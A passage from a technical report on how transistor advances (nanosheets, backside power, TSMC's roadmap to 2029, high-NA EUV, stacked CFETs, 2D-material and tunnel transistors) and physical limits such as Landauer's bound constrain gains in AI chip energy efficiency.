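where 1.5 is half the ratio of silicon's permittivity to that of silicon dioxide. Six nanometres of silicon and an insulator equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide give a length of 3 nanometres. The channel has to be several times longer than this, say 15 nanometres, or the drain starts to control it. Thinning the silicon to 5 nanometres would allow a channel about 9 percent shorter. A fin's thickness depends on etching a tall, narrow wall, while a sheet's depends on growing a film, which manufacturers can control much more precisely.

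Better gate control allows lower leakage, lower voltage, or some of both. The 14-nanometre FinFET that Lundstrom examined needed about 75 millivolts of gate voltage to change its current tenfold. If a nanosheet transistor needed 65, its leakage would be about a quarter of the FinFET's at the same threshold of 0.30 volts. Alternatively, the designer could keep the FinFET's leakage and lower the threshold to 0.26 volts. Lowering the supply by the same 0.04 volts, from 0.70 to 0.66, would then cut the energy of each switching event by 11 percent. The gain is useful but happens only once, because the thermal limit of 60 millivolts still applies.

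Designers can also stack several sheets above the same patch of silicon, so a transistor can deliver more current without taking up more area. They can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas with fins they can change the channel's width only by adding or removing whole fins.

Samsung was the first to manufacture transistors of this type, in 2022. TSMC's first nanosheet node, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026).

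### Power from the back of the chip

A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws more than 1,400 amperes. In a conventional chip, this current enters at the top of the wiring, a dozen or more layers of metal that also carry signals, and flows down through progressively thinner wires to the transistors. The voltage lost on the way is the current times the resistance, so even 35 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by about 50 millivolts. Shrinking the wires increases the loss, because halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per unit of length.

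Designers have to set the supply voltage high enough for the worst-placed transistor. If the supply must be at 0.75 volts for that transistor to get the 0.70 it needs, better-placed circuits run at a higher voltage than they need. By the CV² rule, removing this 0.05-volt margin entirely would save up to 13 percent of the switching energy.

Backside power delivery removes much of it. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, flips the wafer over, thins the silicon from behind, makes contacts through the remaining silicon, and lays thick power wires on the back. The current then has a short, wide path. The front has more room for signal wires, so designers less often have to spread circuits out or route signals the long way round.

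AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* describes three versions of the idea. Imec, a Belgian research institute, buries power rails beside the transistors and connects them to the back through tiny vertical wires. Intel calls its version PowerVia. TSMC's Super Power Rail connects the back wiring directly to each transistor's source and drain. This shortens the path further, but it is harder to manufacture than PowerVia, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*.

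However, backside power makes chips harder to cool. In a conventional package, heat leaves the transistors through the solid silicon behind them. Backside power leaves little of that silicon, so heat spreads out less from hot spots. The heat also has to cross layers of wiring, where the glassy insulation conducts heat only about a hundredth as well as silicon. Tom's Hardware reports that designers moving to A16, the first TSMC node with Super Power Rail, must therefore plan for hot spots when they place circuits, and must also redesign the whole power network. The extra work is worthwhile mainly for large chips with high power draw, which at present means AI chips.

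### TSMC's roadmap to 2029

TSMC plans to introduce a new process every year for consumer electronics, with an emphasis on cost and reuse of existing designs, and one with backside power every two years for AI and other high-performance chips (Van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U*).

The table gives TSMC's stated gains. Most come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, from an April announcement by TSMC (2026), and from its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The figure for A12 comes from a November forum in Munich, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). N3E and N3P are versions of the 3-nanometre generation that preceded N2.

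| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Or power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | late 2026 | N3E | +18% | −36% | logic × 1.2, whole chip × 1.15 |
| A16 (backside power) | about the end of 2026 to 2027 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | whole chip × 1.07–1.10 |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | logic × 1.02–1.03 |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | logic × 1.23, whole chip almost × 1.2 |
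| A13 | 2029 | A14 | higher, no figure | lower, no figure | 6% less area |
| A12 (backside power) | 2029 | N3P | no figure | 2.3 times the efficiency | no figure |

The date for TSMC's A16 process depends on what counts as production. Kevin Zhang of TSMC says in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) that the process will be ready in 2026 but that, based on customers' plans, volume production will be in 2027. IT之家 expects large-scale production to start around the turn of the year and the first chips to follow about a year later. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman GPUs.

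The later dates are plans, but they are at an advanced stage. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the factories and reach full output, so anything that will ship in quantity by 2030 is already in development. By July 2026, A14 test chips had reached close to 90 percent of the intended transistor performance, and close to 90 percent of the 256-megabit test memories worked.

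These improvements are smaller than those of earlier generations. TSMC states that its 7-nanometre process of 2018 used 55 percent less power than its 16-nanometre process of about three years earlier and had three times the logic density. A14 comes about three years after N2 and offers at most 30 percent less power and 1.23 times the logic density.

### Faster or more frugal

The speed and power columns show two ways to use the same improvement, so a chip cannot get both gains in full. A better transistor delivers the same current at a lower voltage. A designer can keep the voltage and run the clock faster, or keep the clock speed and lower the voltage. Settings in between give part of each gain.

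Energy efficiency depends heavily on whether A14 is run for higher speed or lower power. At the same power as N2, it performs up to 15 percent more operations per second, and therefore up to 15 percent more per joule. At the same speed as N2, it uses up to 30 percent less power, which gives up to 43 percent more operations per joule (1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43). The second option is more efficient because it lowers the voltage, and energy depends on the square of the voltage. But it provides no extra speed from each transistor.

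The gains TSMC quotes for A14 also depend on the baseline. At the Munich forum, TSMC compared A14 with N2P and quoted up to 14 percent more speed or 23 percent less power, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14*. The 23 percent is consistent with the 30 percent power saving claimed against N2 if N2P uses about 9 percent less power than N2, which is plausible for an improved successor. The speed figures agree less well. TSMC rates N2P as 5 percent faster than N2, so another 14 percent would make A14 about 20 percent faster than N2, more than the 10 to 15 percent the company gave in July.

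A12's factor of 2.3 is harder to check because TSMC gave no figures for that node when it announced it in April, but it can be estimated by multiplying the company's other claims. N2P does 1.56 times as much work per joule as N3E, A14 does 1.30 times as much as N2P, and backside power contributed a factor of 1.18 to 1.25 when TSMC added it to N2P. The product is 2.4 to 2.5 relative to N3E. N3P is a slightly improved N3E, so 2.3 relative to N3P is about right if designers use every gain to cut power rather than raise speed.

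### Intel and Samsung

Intel brought backside power to market first. It already uses its 18A process, which also has nanosheet transistors, to make the Panther Lake laptop processors, as Wccftech notes. An improved version, 18A-P, is a modest step comparable to N2U. The next full node, 14A, is due around 2027 or 2028, and in 2025 Intel set a target for it of 15 to 20 percent more performance per watt than 18A.

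Intel's early start has not put it ahead overall. The analysis firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that TSMC's N2 fits about 313 million transistors into a square millimetre of its densest logic, compared with 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2-nanometre process, SF2. These figures don't cover speed, power or yield (the share of chips that work). Manufacturers publish gains only against their own older nodes, so a fair comparison of efficiency would require all three companies to build the same design.

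Samsung had a similar experience with nanosheets. It introduced them more than three years before TSMC but struggled with yield and attracted few large customers. In 2024 it scheduled backside power for 2027, in a process called SF2Z, and a year later it postponed its 1.4-nanometre node from 2027 to 2029. On these plans, neither rival offers AI developers much faster improvement than TSMC before 2030, although either could add manufacturing capacity.

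### How a chip gets its pattern

Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, then shine light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, to project a reduced image of the pattern onto the film. They wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and the remaining film protects the material beneath it while they etch the rest. A leading chip needs dozens of layers patterned this way, each aligned to within a few nanometres of the others.

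The narrowest line that one exposure can print is about

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process and is rarely much below 0.3. Older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. With k at 0.3, they print lines of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Nearly everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machines work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Their standard aperture is 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nanometres at the same k.

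High-NA EUV raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 and lowers the resolution limit to about 7 nanometres. Manufacturers can make such fine patterns without it by splitting them between two or more exposures, but each extra exposure adds cost and a chance of misalignment. High-NA machines therefore mainly save manufacturing steps, and they do not make a transistor of a given size more efficient.

They also have a disadvantage for AI chips, because each exposure covers only about 430 square millimetres, half the usual area. To keep the wider cones of light from overlapping at the mask, the optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A full-size field of 26 by 33 millimetres would then need a pattern 264 millimetres long, but today's masks are only 6 inches (152 millimetres) wide. Each of Blackwell's dies is nearly twice the area of one exposure, so a die like it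 would have to be stitched together from two.

Manufacturers will start high-NA production with 6-inch masks, but 12-inch masks should end stitching and raise output (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML, TSMC to advance transition to large-format EUV photomasks*). ASML announced the change jointly with Intel, Samsung and TSMC in September 2026, but only TSMC gave dates (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). TSMC plans to use high-NA machines in volume production from 2030, to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031, and to be fully ready for them by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock*).

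Intel moved first and in 2026 is using high-NA machines to develop 14A, its first node to depend on them. TSMC will reach A13 and A12 without them. Zhang told Tom's Hardware that his engineers keep finding ways to shrink circuits with existing EUV machines and called the new ones "very, very expensive". In October an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, whether adopting them later than competitors was a disadvantage. Wei said it was not, and that the technology would be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Since A14 and A12 do not need high-NA printing, the delay should have little effect on AI chips before 2030, though it matters more for later ones.

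### Why on-chip memory shrinks more slowly

Static random-access memory, or SRAM, is the fast memory on the processor. Each cell stores one bit using six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, each driving the other's input, which hold the bit. The other two connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it.

Logic circuits have become denser partly because designers found ways to use fewer fins per transistor and to pack the wires more tightly. SRAM cells already had close to the fewest fins and the tightest wiring possible. Random variation between transistors also makes SRAM harder to shrink. The mismatch between neighbouring transistors grows as they get smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their area. A logic circuit can tolerate one slow transistor in a long chain, but an SRAM cell with two badly matched inverters may lose its bit when the chip reads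 it. A 50-megabyte cache, the size of the H100's, has about 400 million cells, and nearly all of them must work. Lowering the supply voltage makes such failures more likely, so SRAM also limits how far designers can reduce it.

TSMC's standard SRAM cell did not shrink between N5 and the next generation, N3E, although logic became about 1.6 times as dense. This is one reason TSMC quotes separate density figures for logic and for a whole chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the whole-chip figure is for a chip with 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages and hardly shrink.

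A14 may be an exception. At the Munich forum, TSMC said A14 would have an SRAM density of 48 megabits per square millimetre. That is 1.28 times the density of N2P, a larger gain than the 1.23 times for logic. It is consistent with the company's figure of almost 1.2 times for the whole chip if analog circuits become only about 4 percent denser. One good generation would not make up for the years in which SRAM density did not improve, but AI chips would benefit directly because they would need to fetch fewer numbers from outside the chip.

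### About half of the trend

N3P entered production in late 2024 and A12 is due in 2029. A 2.3-fold gain over five years is 18 percent a year (2.3^(1/5) = 1.18), while AI chips have achieved 40 percent a year. Because growth rates compound, they should be compared by logarithms, and by that measure the transistor gain is about half as large (ln 1.18 ÷ ln 1.40 = 0.49). Five years at 40 percent a year is a factor of 5.4. Better transistors would supply a factor of 2.3, and something else has to supply another factor of 2.3.

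Eighteen percent a year is probably near the top of the range. It assumes that designers use the whole improvement to cut power, which chip companies rarely do because buyers also want speed. If they used it all for speed, TSMC's figures for N2P, A14 and backside power would combine to a 1.48-fold speedup over N3E, or about 1.4-fold over N3P, and operations per joule would grow by only about 7 percent a year. Dally credited manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain over ten years, or about 10 percent a year, which lies between the two.

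The rest must come from getting more arithmetic out of each unit of switching energy. Halving number formats again, from 4 bits to 2, could in principle supply most of it, but only if models stay accurate with so few possible values. Designers can also convert more of the remaining long-format circuits to shorter formats, skip more multiplications by zero, or run more silicon at a lower voltage and speed, at a higher cost.

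TSMC is putting much of its effort into the packaging around the transistors. For 2028, it plans packages that hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Their area would be 14 times what a lithography machine can print at once, up from 5.5 times in 2026. A bigger package shortens the distance that data travels between dies. TSMC also says that optical links are twice as power-efficient inside the package as in plug-in modules on the circuit board. These savings lower the electricity bill for running a model but barely change a chip's peak operations per watt.

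## What could replace today's transistors in the 2030s?

After 2030, chipmakers expect to raise density mainly by stacking transistors, because they cannot shorten silicon channels much further. Stacking could roughly double the number of transistors in a given area. But a stacked transistor is subject to the same thermal limit on switching as today's, so the energy savings will probably be smaller than the gain in density. Devices that could run at far lower voltages exist only in laboratories, and most of them deliver too little current.

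### Why silicon channels cannot keep shrinking

The channel of a leading transistor is now about 15 nanometres long. To shorten it, manufacturers would have to thin the silicon, because the drain's influence reaches farther into a thicker channel. A 10-nanometre channel needs a sheet about 3 nanometres thick if the insulator is equivalent to 0.9 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) likewise put the required thickness well under 5 nanometres for gates shorter than 10 nanometres in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*.

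Silicon that thin conducts badly. An electron confined in a sheet has a minimum energy proportional to 1/thickness². No sheet is perfectly flat, so this energy varies along the channel, which scatters electrons. A bump of a given height changes the energy in proportion to 1/thickness³, and the scattering rate is proportional to the square of that change. Once this effect dominates, below roughly 4 nanometres, mobility (how readily electrons move in an electric field) falls with the sixth power of thickness. Going from 4 nanometres to 3 would then cut mobility by a factor of more than 5.

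The same bumps make transistors differ from one another. Adding or removing one atomic layer of silicon, 0.14 nanometres thick, shifts the threshold voltage by about 4 millivolts in a 3-nanometre sheet. In a 2-nanometre sheet the shift is about 14 millivolts, enough to change the leakage by a factor of 1.7. Dopant atoms also cause variation. A channel measuring 15 by 16 by 6 nanometres, doped as heavily as the last flat transistors were, would contain about seven dopant atoms, give or take two or three by chance. Manufacturers therefore leave these channels almost undoped and set the threshold by choosing the gate metal, although the metal also varies randomly.

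Tunnelling sets a harder limit. An electron has some chance of passing straight through the barrier between source and drain, even without enough energy to climb over it. For a rectangular barrier, the probability is about

exp(−10.2 × √(mass × height) × length)

with the electron's effective mass as a fraction of a free electron's, the height in electronvolts and the length in nanometres. For silicon, with a mass of 0.19 and a barrier of 0.3, the probability rises about twelvefold for each nanometre removed from the channel. It is around 3 in 100 billion at 10 nanometres and 5 in a million at 5 nanometres. By then tunnelling is about as large as the thermal leakage over the barrier, and cooling the chip would hardly reduce it. Real barriers are rounded at the top, so the problem starts at somewhat longer channels.

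Contacts also take up space. The gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, must fit the gate, an insulating spacer on each side and a metal contact. With a 15-nanometre gate and 5-nanometre spacers, a pitch of 42 nanometres leaves 17 nanometres for the contact, and a narrower contact has more resistance. *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the pitch on imec's roadmap levels off at about 42 nanometres around 2030 and that imec's chief executive does not expect commercial stacked transistors until 2036.

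### How to stack a CMOS pair

A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks the n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS pair. In an ordinary logic cell they sit in separate rows with a gap between them, so stacking removes one row and the gap. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the spacing of the wires that run across it. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, imec expects nanosheet cells to reach 5.5 tracks and CFET cells 3, which would make CFET cells 45 percent shorter at the same wire spacing.

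There are two ways to build one transistor on top of another. In the monolithic method, manufacturers grow one tall stack of silicon and silicon-germanium layers, etch both transistors out of it together, and replace a layer in the middle with an insulator. They then form the lower and upper sources and drains, remove the remaining silicon-germanium and fill the gaps with gate metal. In the sequential method, they build the lower transistor, bond a fresh layer of silicon on top and build the upper transistor in that. Each step is simpler, but manufacturers have to do several critical ones twice, and flipping the wafer distorts it and makes alignment harder. imec believes the monolithic method will reach factories first unless alignment improves.

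In either method, the heat used to make the upper transistor can damage the lower one. In IBM's tests with conventional gates, the heat raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage about a hundredfold, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). A 0.65-volt supply would then be only 0.1 volts above the threshold, instead of the intended 0.3. IBM largely avoided the damage by changing how it makes the gates.

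Designers want several threshold voltages on one chip, but heat also restricts the choice. Stacked sheets leave little room between them to vary the thickness of the gate metal, and the usual alternative, diffusing lanthanum through the insulator, requires a high temperature. imec adds the lanthanum halfway through depositing the insulator, when a milder anneal is enough. In a CFET test structure, this shifted the threshold by about 30 millivolts, which changes leakage roughly threefold.

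### Contacts, yield and heat

Wires from the front of the wafer must go around the upper transistor to reach the lower one, which takes up some of the area that stacking saves. Contacting the lower transistor from the back avoids this. In imec's earlier process, the lower source and drain grew partly from the silicon beneath them, so their size varied and they left little room for metal. Adding an insulating layer under them early in fabrication cut the access resistance from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres and raised the drive current fivefold. The share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45 to 85 percent.

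That is good progress for a research line but far from what a processor needs. For a circuit of 1,000 transistors to have a 50 percent chance of having no defects, 99.93 percent of transistors must work. A chip with 100 billion transistors can tolerate only a few failures outside spare memory rows and other blocks that it can switch off.

Stacked transistors also run hotter, because the upper device is farther from the silicon that carries heat away and the two devices warm each other. *A Novel Thermal Network Model and Electro-Thermal Coupling Study* (2025) finds that this mutual heating is more severe in CFETs than in nanosheet transistors placed side by side. Shahin, Benkhelifa and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Heating and Parasitic Effects in Multi-Tier CFET Design*, simulated an ordinary two-level CFET and found peak temperature rises of 62 kelvin in the n-type transistor and 74 kelvin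 in the p-type. With two CFETs stacked, making four levels, the upper pair warmed by 83.5 and 98.5 kelvin, and by up to 171 kelvin when the simulation included an inverter's full wiring.

These figures are best read as upper bounds because each simulated transistor stays on, whereas a transistor in a logic circuit conducts mainly in short bursts. Warming still matters because the thermal limit is proportional to absolute temperature. At 74 kelvin above room temperature, the limit rises from 60 to about 75 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. A transistor with a 0.30-volt threshold would then leak ten times as much, even if the threshold did not change.

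### IBM's nanostack and Samsung's stacked transistor

In June, IBM (2026) announced a sequential design called nanostack. IBM said the design would fit nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice the density of the 2-nanometre technology it unveiled in 2021. It also projected up to 50 percent more performance or 70 percent better energy efficiency than the 2021 technology. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) notes that the performance and efficiency figures describe different operating points, so no single chip would achieve both.

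IBM's nanostack design has two unusual features. The first is that the upper transistor is offset sideways from the lower one, so wires can reach each directly. The offset also leaves room for wider sheets, with up to 65 percent more effective gate width per cell than in an aligned stack. The second is that the two levels use silicon cut along different crystal planes, because electrons move best along one plane and holes along another. In IBM's layouts, a standard cell occupies about 6,045 square nanometres at the 2-nanometre node, 3,953 in an aligned stack and 2,958 in nanostack.

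IBM's measured results are more modest. Its experiments covered the bonding process, the two kinds of channel and a working two-transistor inverter. The bonding layer was under 30 nanometres thick and uniform to within 1.5 nanometres across a 300-millimetre wafer. The transistors needed 68 to 70 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, which is very good for a device at this stage but still above the thermal limit.

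The density depends on the counting method. "Fingernail" meant about 150 square millimetres, so IBM's figure works out at 667 million transistors per square millimetre. More Than Moore applied a standard formula based on a typical mix of logic cells and got 548 million at best and about 382 million at worst. The same method gives 236 million for TSMC's N2, so nanostack would be 1.6 to 2.3 times as dense as N2. (TechInsights' higher estimate for N2 uses a different basis, and the two shouldn't be mixed.)

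IBM's efficiency projection looks less impressive beside TSMC's roadmap. Taken literally, 70 percent better efficiency means 1.7 times as many operations per joule, and IBM thinks production could begin in about 2031 at the earliest. TSMC's stated gains for A14 and backside power multiply to between 1.7 and 1.8 times the efficiency of N2, and TSMC plans to have both in A12 by 2029. If IBM's 2-nanometre technology is about as efficient as N2, nanostack would arrive about two years after A12 with similar efficiency and much higher density. At the same speed, it would also produce about 18 percent more heat per unit of area than its predecessor, because density doubles while energy per operation falls by only 41 percent.

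IBM's record since its last announcement is another reason for caution about the schedule. No factory has yet matched the best-case density IBM gave for its 2-nanometre technology in 2021. Rapidus, the Japanese company that licensed the technology, has made working transistors but is reportedly struggling to turn them into working memory cells, which puts its 2027 production date at risk (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*).

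Samsung has concentrated on making a stacked transistor small enough for production. Its paper *From GAA to 3D Stacked FET* describes devices with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres and three nanosheets in each transistor of the pair. The extra sheets keep the current up in a smaller footprint. Samsung measured on and off currents for both types of transistor and compared devices across the wafer, but these measurements were of individual transistors and give little indication of how a circuit would perform.

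Intel and TSMC have published results for CFET circuits. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes Intel's CFET inverters, which have a 45-nanometre pitch, back-side power and two sheets in each transistor. Intel tested them at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt. According to the market-research firm TrendForce, TSMC has used about 1,000 stacked transistors to make a ring oscillator, which is a loop of inverters that switch one another in turn. TSMC's circuit is the strongest evidence so far that CFETs can be manufactured, because so many transistors work together in it.

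### Channels a few atoms thick

Some semiconductors naturally form sheets. One layer of molybdenum disulfide is a plane of molybdenum atoms between two planes of sulphur, about 0.65 nanometres thick. Every layer has the same thickness, and the surfaces have few unfinished bonds, so the material avoids the steep loss of mobility that occurs in thin silicon. With an insulator equivalent to 0.9 nanometres of silicon dioxide, the drain's influence fades over such a short distance that a channel of about 5 nanometres could work, half the minimum length for silicon 3 nanometres thick.

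These materials also suppress tunnelling. Electrons in molybdenum disulfide have an effective mass of about 0.5, compared with silicon's 0.19. By the formula above, this difference reduces tunnelling through a 5-nanometre barrier by a factor of about 2,000.

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to mass-produce transistors made from films three atoms thick. High-quality films often grow at over 800 °C, which is too hot for a wafer that already carries circuits. Researchers therefore grow the films elsewhere and transfer them to the wafer, which can tear or contaminate them. The standard method of doping silicon, firing dopant atoms into it, badly damages these films.

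Contacts are the largest electrical problem. Where metal touches the film, an energy barrier forms that electrons or holes must cross, and changing the metal shifts the barrier less than simple theory predicts. Wong and colleagues give a target contact resistance of under 100 ohm-micrometres at low voltage. Even at 100 ohm-micrometres, a current of 1 milliampere per micrometre of width, roughly what good silicon transistors deliver, would lose 0.1 volts at each contact, out of a supply of about 0.7 volts. The problem is worse in p-type devices than in n-type ones because the barrier for holes is usually higher and because processing defects tend to make the material more n-type.

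In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC reported the most advanced attempt yet to make both types at realistic dimensions, described in Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026). They built n-type transistors from molybdenum disulfide and p-type transistors from tungsten diselenide on a single 300-millimetre wafer, the size that leading factories use. The gate pitch was 50 nanometres, and the channels were as short as 28 nanometres. Ninety-four percent of the transistors worked, meaning each one's largest current was more than 100,000 times its smallest.

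The team reversed the usual order of construction, in which metal goes on top of the fragile film. They etched trenches, filled them with tungsten to serve as contacts, laid the film across them and deposited the gate last. A single EUV exposure printed the fine features. Earlier devices had relied on large contacts to keep resistance down, which made a tight pitch impossible. Both the n-type and p-type transistors switched off at zero gate voltage, as CMOS requires, and the p-type devices performed nearly as well as the best made individually in laboratories.

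The test for a working transistor was lenient about on-current. It required a ratio of 100,000 between on- and off-current, so a device that carried a thousandth of silicon's current would pass if its leakage were low enough. The insulator was equivalent to about 2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, twice as thick as a product would need, which limits the current. In a separate study in 2025, TSMC found that reducing this equivalent thickness from 2 nanometres to 1 increased the on-current two- to threefold. The transistors in that study still needed more than 100 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, which is worse than today's silicon. The June devices had 28-nanometre channels, longer than silicon channels already in production, so they didn't test the main advantage of a thin channel.

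At a transistor yield of 94 percent, only 69 percent of six-transistor memory cells would work. The team also placed the films in small pieces, since nobody can yet transfer clean films over whole wafers at production speed. Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer* also lists controllable doping and long-term reliability data as missing. The threshold voltage of some 2D transistors depends on the voltages previously applied, so it is hard to promise years of steady operation. 2D transistors may first be used commercially in simple circuits among the wiring layers or on the back of a silicon chip, where speed matters less.

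### Transistors that beat the thermal limit

2D transistors and CFETs still work by raising and lowering a thermal barrier, so at room temperature they need at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change the current tenfold. In a tunnel transistor, electrons instead start in a filled energy band in the source and tunnel into an empty band in the channel. The gate moves the channel's band up or down, and current flows only when the two bands overlap. The source has no states for electrons to occupy just above its filled band, and this gap cuts off the high-energy electrons that cause leakage in an ordinary transistor.

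Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would cut the energy used each time a transistor switches to 18 percent of today's level, but tunnelling carries little current. In 2016, a group at Lund University made a nanowire device that needed only 48 millivolts for a tenfold change in current. At 0.3 volts, however, it delivered about 10 microamperes per micrometre, around a hundredth of what silicon delivers at its normal voltage. A circuit built from such devices would switch about 40 times more slowly if the capacitance were the same.

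A group at MIT narrowed the gap in 2024 with nanowires of gallium antimonide and indium arsenide. Their transistors reached 300 microamperes per micrometre at 0.3 volts and also beat the thermal limit. By the same estimate, a circuit made from them would be only about 40 percent slower than a silicon one. Many AI developers might accept that in order to use a fifth of the energy, since they can easily divide their work among more circuits. However, steep switching usually covers only part of the range between off and on, because defects at the junction let electrons through early. Manufacturers would also need a matching p-type device and a way to make billions of nearly identical junctions from materials that are hard to grow on silicon.

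Negative-capacitance transistors keep the silicon channel but add a ferroelectric to the insulator. A ferroelectric is a material whose internal charges line up and reinforce one another. In the right conditions, the voltage across it falls as its charge rises, so the voltage at the channel changes by more than the voltage on the gate. In principle, a change of less than 60 millivolts in gate voltage could then change the current tenfold, even though electrons still have to cross an ordinary thermal barrier.

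Researchers still dispute whether this amplification can be sustained in a fast logic circuit. Many of the published steep curves show hysteresis, meaning that the transistor switches at a different voltage when the gate voltage is rising than when it is falling. This suggests that the ferroelectric was flipping between two stored states, which is useful for memory but a fault in logic. A more dependable benefit is a better insulator. In 2022, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, made a 2-nanometre film of hafnium and zirconium oxides that acted like about 0.65 nanometres of silicon dioxide without slowing the electrons beneath. Such a film improves gate control but does not break the thermal limit.

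### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms, usually 1 to 2 nanometres across. Electrons and holes both travel through it with little scattering, and because it is so thin, a gate wrapped around it controls the current very well. The thermal limit still applies, so the benefit would come from carrying the same current at a lower voltage.

In 2019, researchers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, a much larger circuit than anyone has reported for CFETs. However, its transistors were far bigger than those in leading silicon chips. Purity is a manufacturing problem because about a third of nanotubes grow as metals, which conduct regardless of the gate voltage. Sorting can reduce that to around one in a million, but a chip with 100 billion transistors and five tubes in each would still contain about 500,000 metallic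 ones. The tubes also need to lie parallel and evenly spaced, at 100 or more per micrometre, and stable n-type devices are difficult to make.

One advantage of nanotubes for stacking is that manufacturers can deposit them at low temperatures, so adding an upper layer need not damage the transistors below. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports a Chinese team's progress in building stacked transistors with nanotubes.

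| Device | Stage in late 2026 | Expected gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked silicon (CFET) | Inverters at 45 nm pitch; ring oscillator with about 1,000 transistors | Up to about half the cell area; modest energy saving | Heat, contacts to the lower device, yield |
| 2D-material channel | Both types on one 300 mm wafer at 50 nm pitch | Channels well below 10 nm with low leakage | Contact resistance, film transfer, p-type devices, reliability |
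| Tunnel transistor | Individual laboratory devices | About a fifth of the switching energy at 0.3 volts | Low current, defects at the junction, no matching p-type device |
| Negative-capacitance transistor | Experimental transistors and gate insulators | Lower voltage if the amplification proves usable; otherwise a better insulator | Hysteresis, doubt about behaviour at speed |
| Carbon-nanotube transistor | 16-bit processor with large transistors; research on stacking | Same current at a lower voltage; layers added at low temperature | Metallic tubes, even spacing, stable n-type devices |

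## How much energy must a computation cost?

It is physically possible to compute with a tiny fraction of the energy that chips use today, but conventional (CMOS) circuits can achieve only part of that saving. The most detailed estimate for CMOS, a 2023 model by Ho and colleagues, gives a maximum efficiency of about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100. At the recent improvement rate of 40 percent a year, reaching that limit would take 16 years. But the typical transistor in the model uses less than a hundredth of the energy of a real one. With voltages and wire lengths closer to what industry roadmaps support, the limit is nearer 20 times the efficiency of 2026 chips.

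### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a box holds a single gas particle whose position stores a bit, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. To erase the bit, a piston pushes the particle into the left half, wherever it was before. A one-particle gas has pressure kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and v the volume. The work of halving the volume from V to V/2 is therefore

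∫ (kT/v) dv, taken from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The particle's energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

*Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations* (Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, 2014) reaches the same result for any kind of switch. An unknown bit has two possible states and an erased bit has one, so erasure lowers its entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so erasing the bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. According to Markov, experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012.

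The limit applies only to steps that lose information. An inverter loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so it loses information. Zhirnov and colleagues show that a switch that loses no information could change state using almost no energy if it did so slowly enough, which is the idea behind reversible computing. An ordinary CMOS gate gains nothing from this, because it turns its stored energy into heat in every cycle whether or not it has lost information.

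### Why a reliable switch needs more

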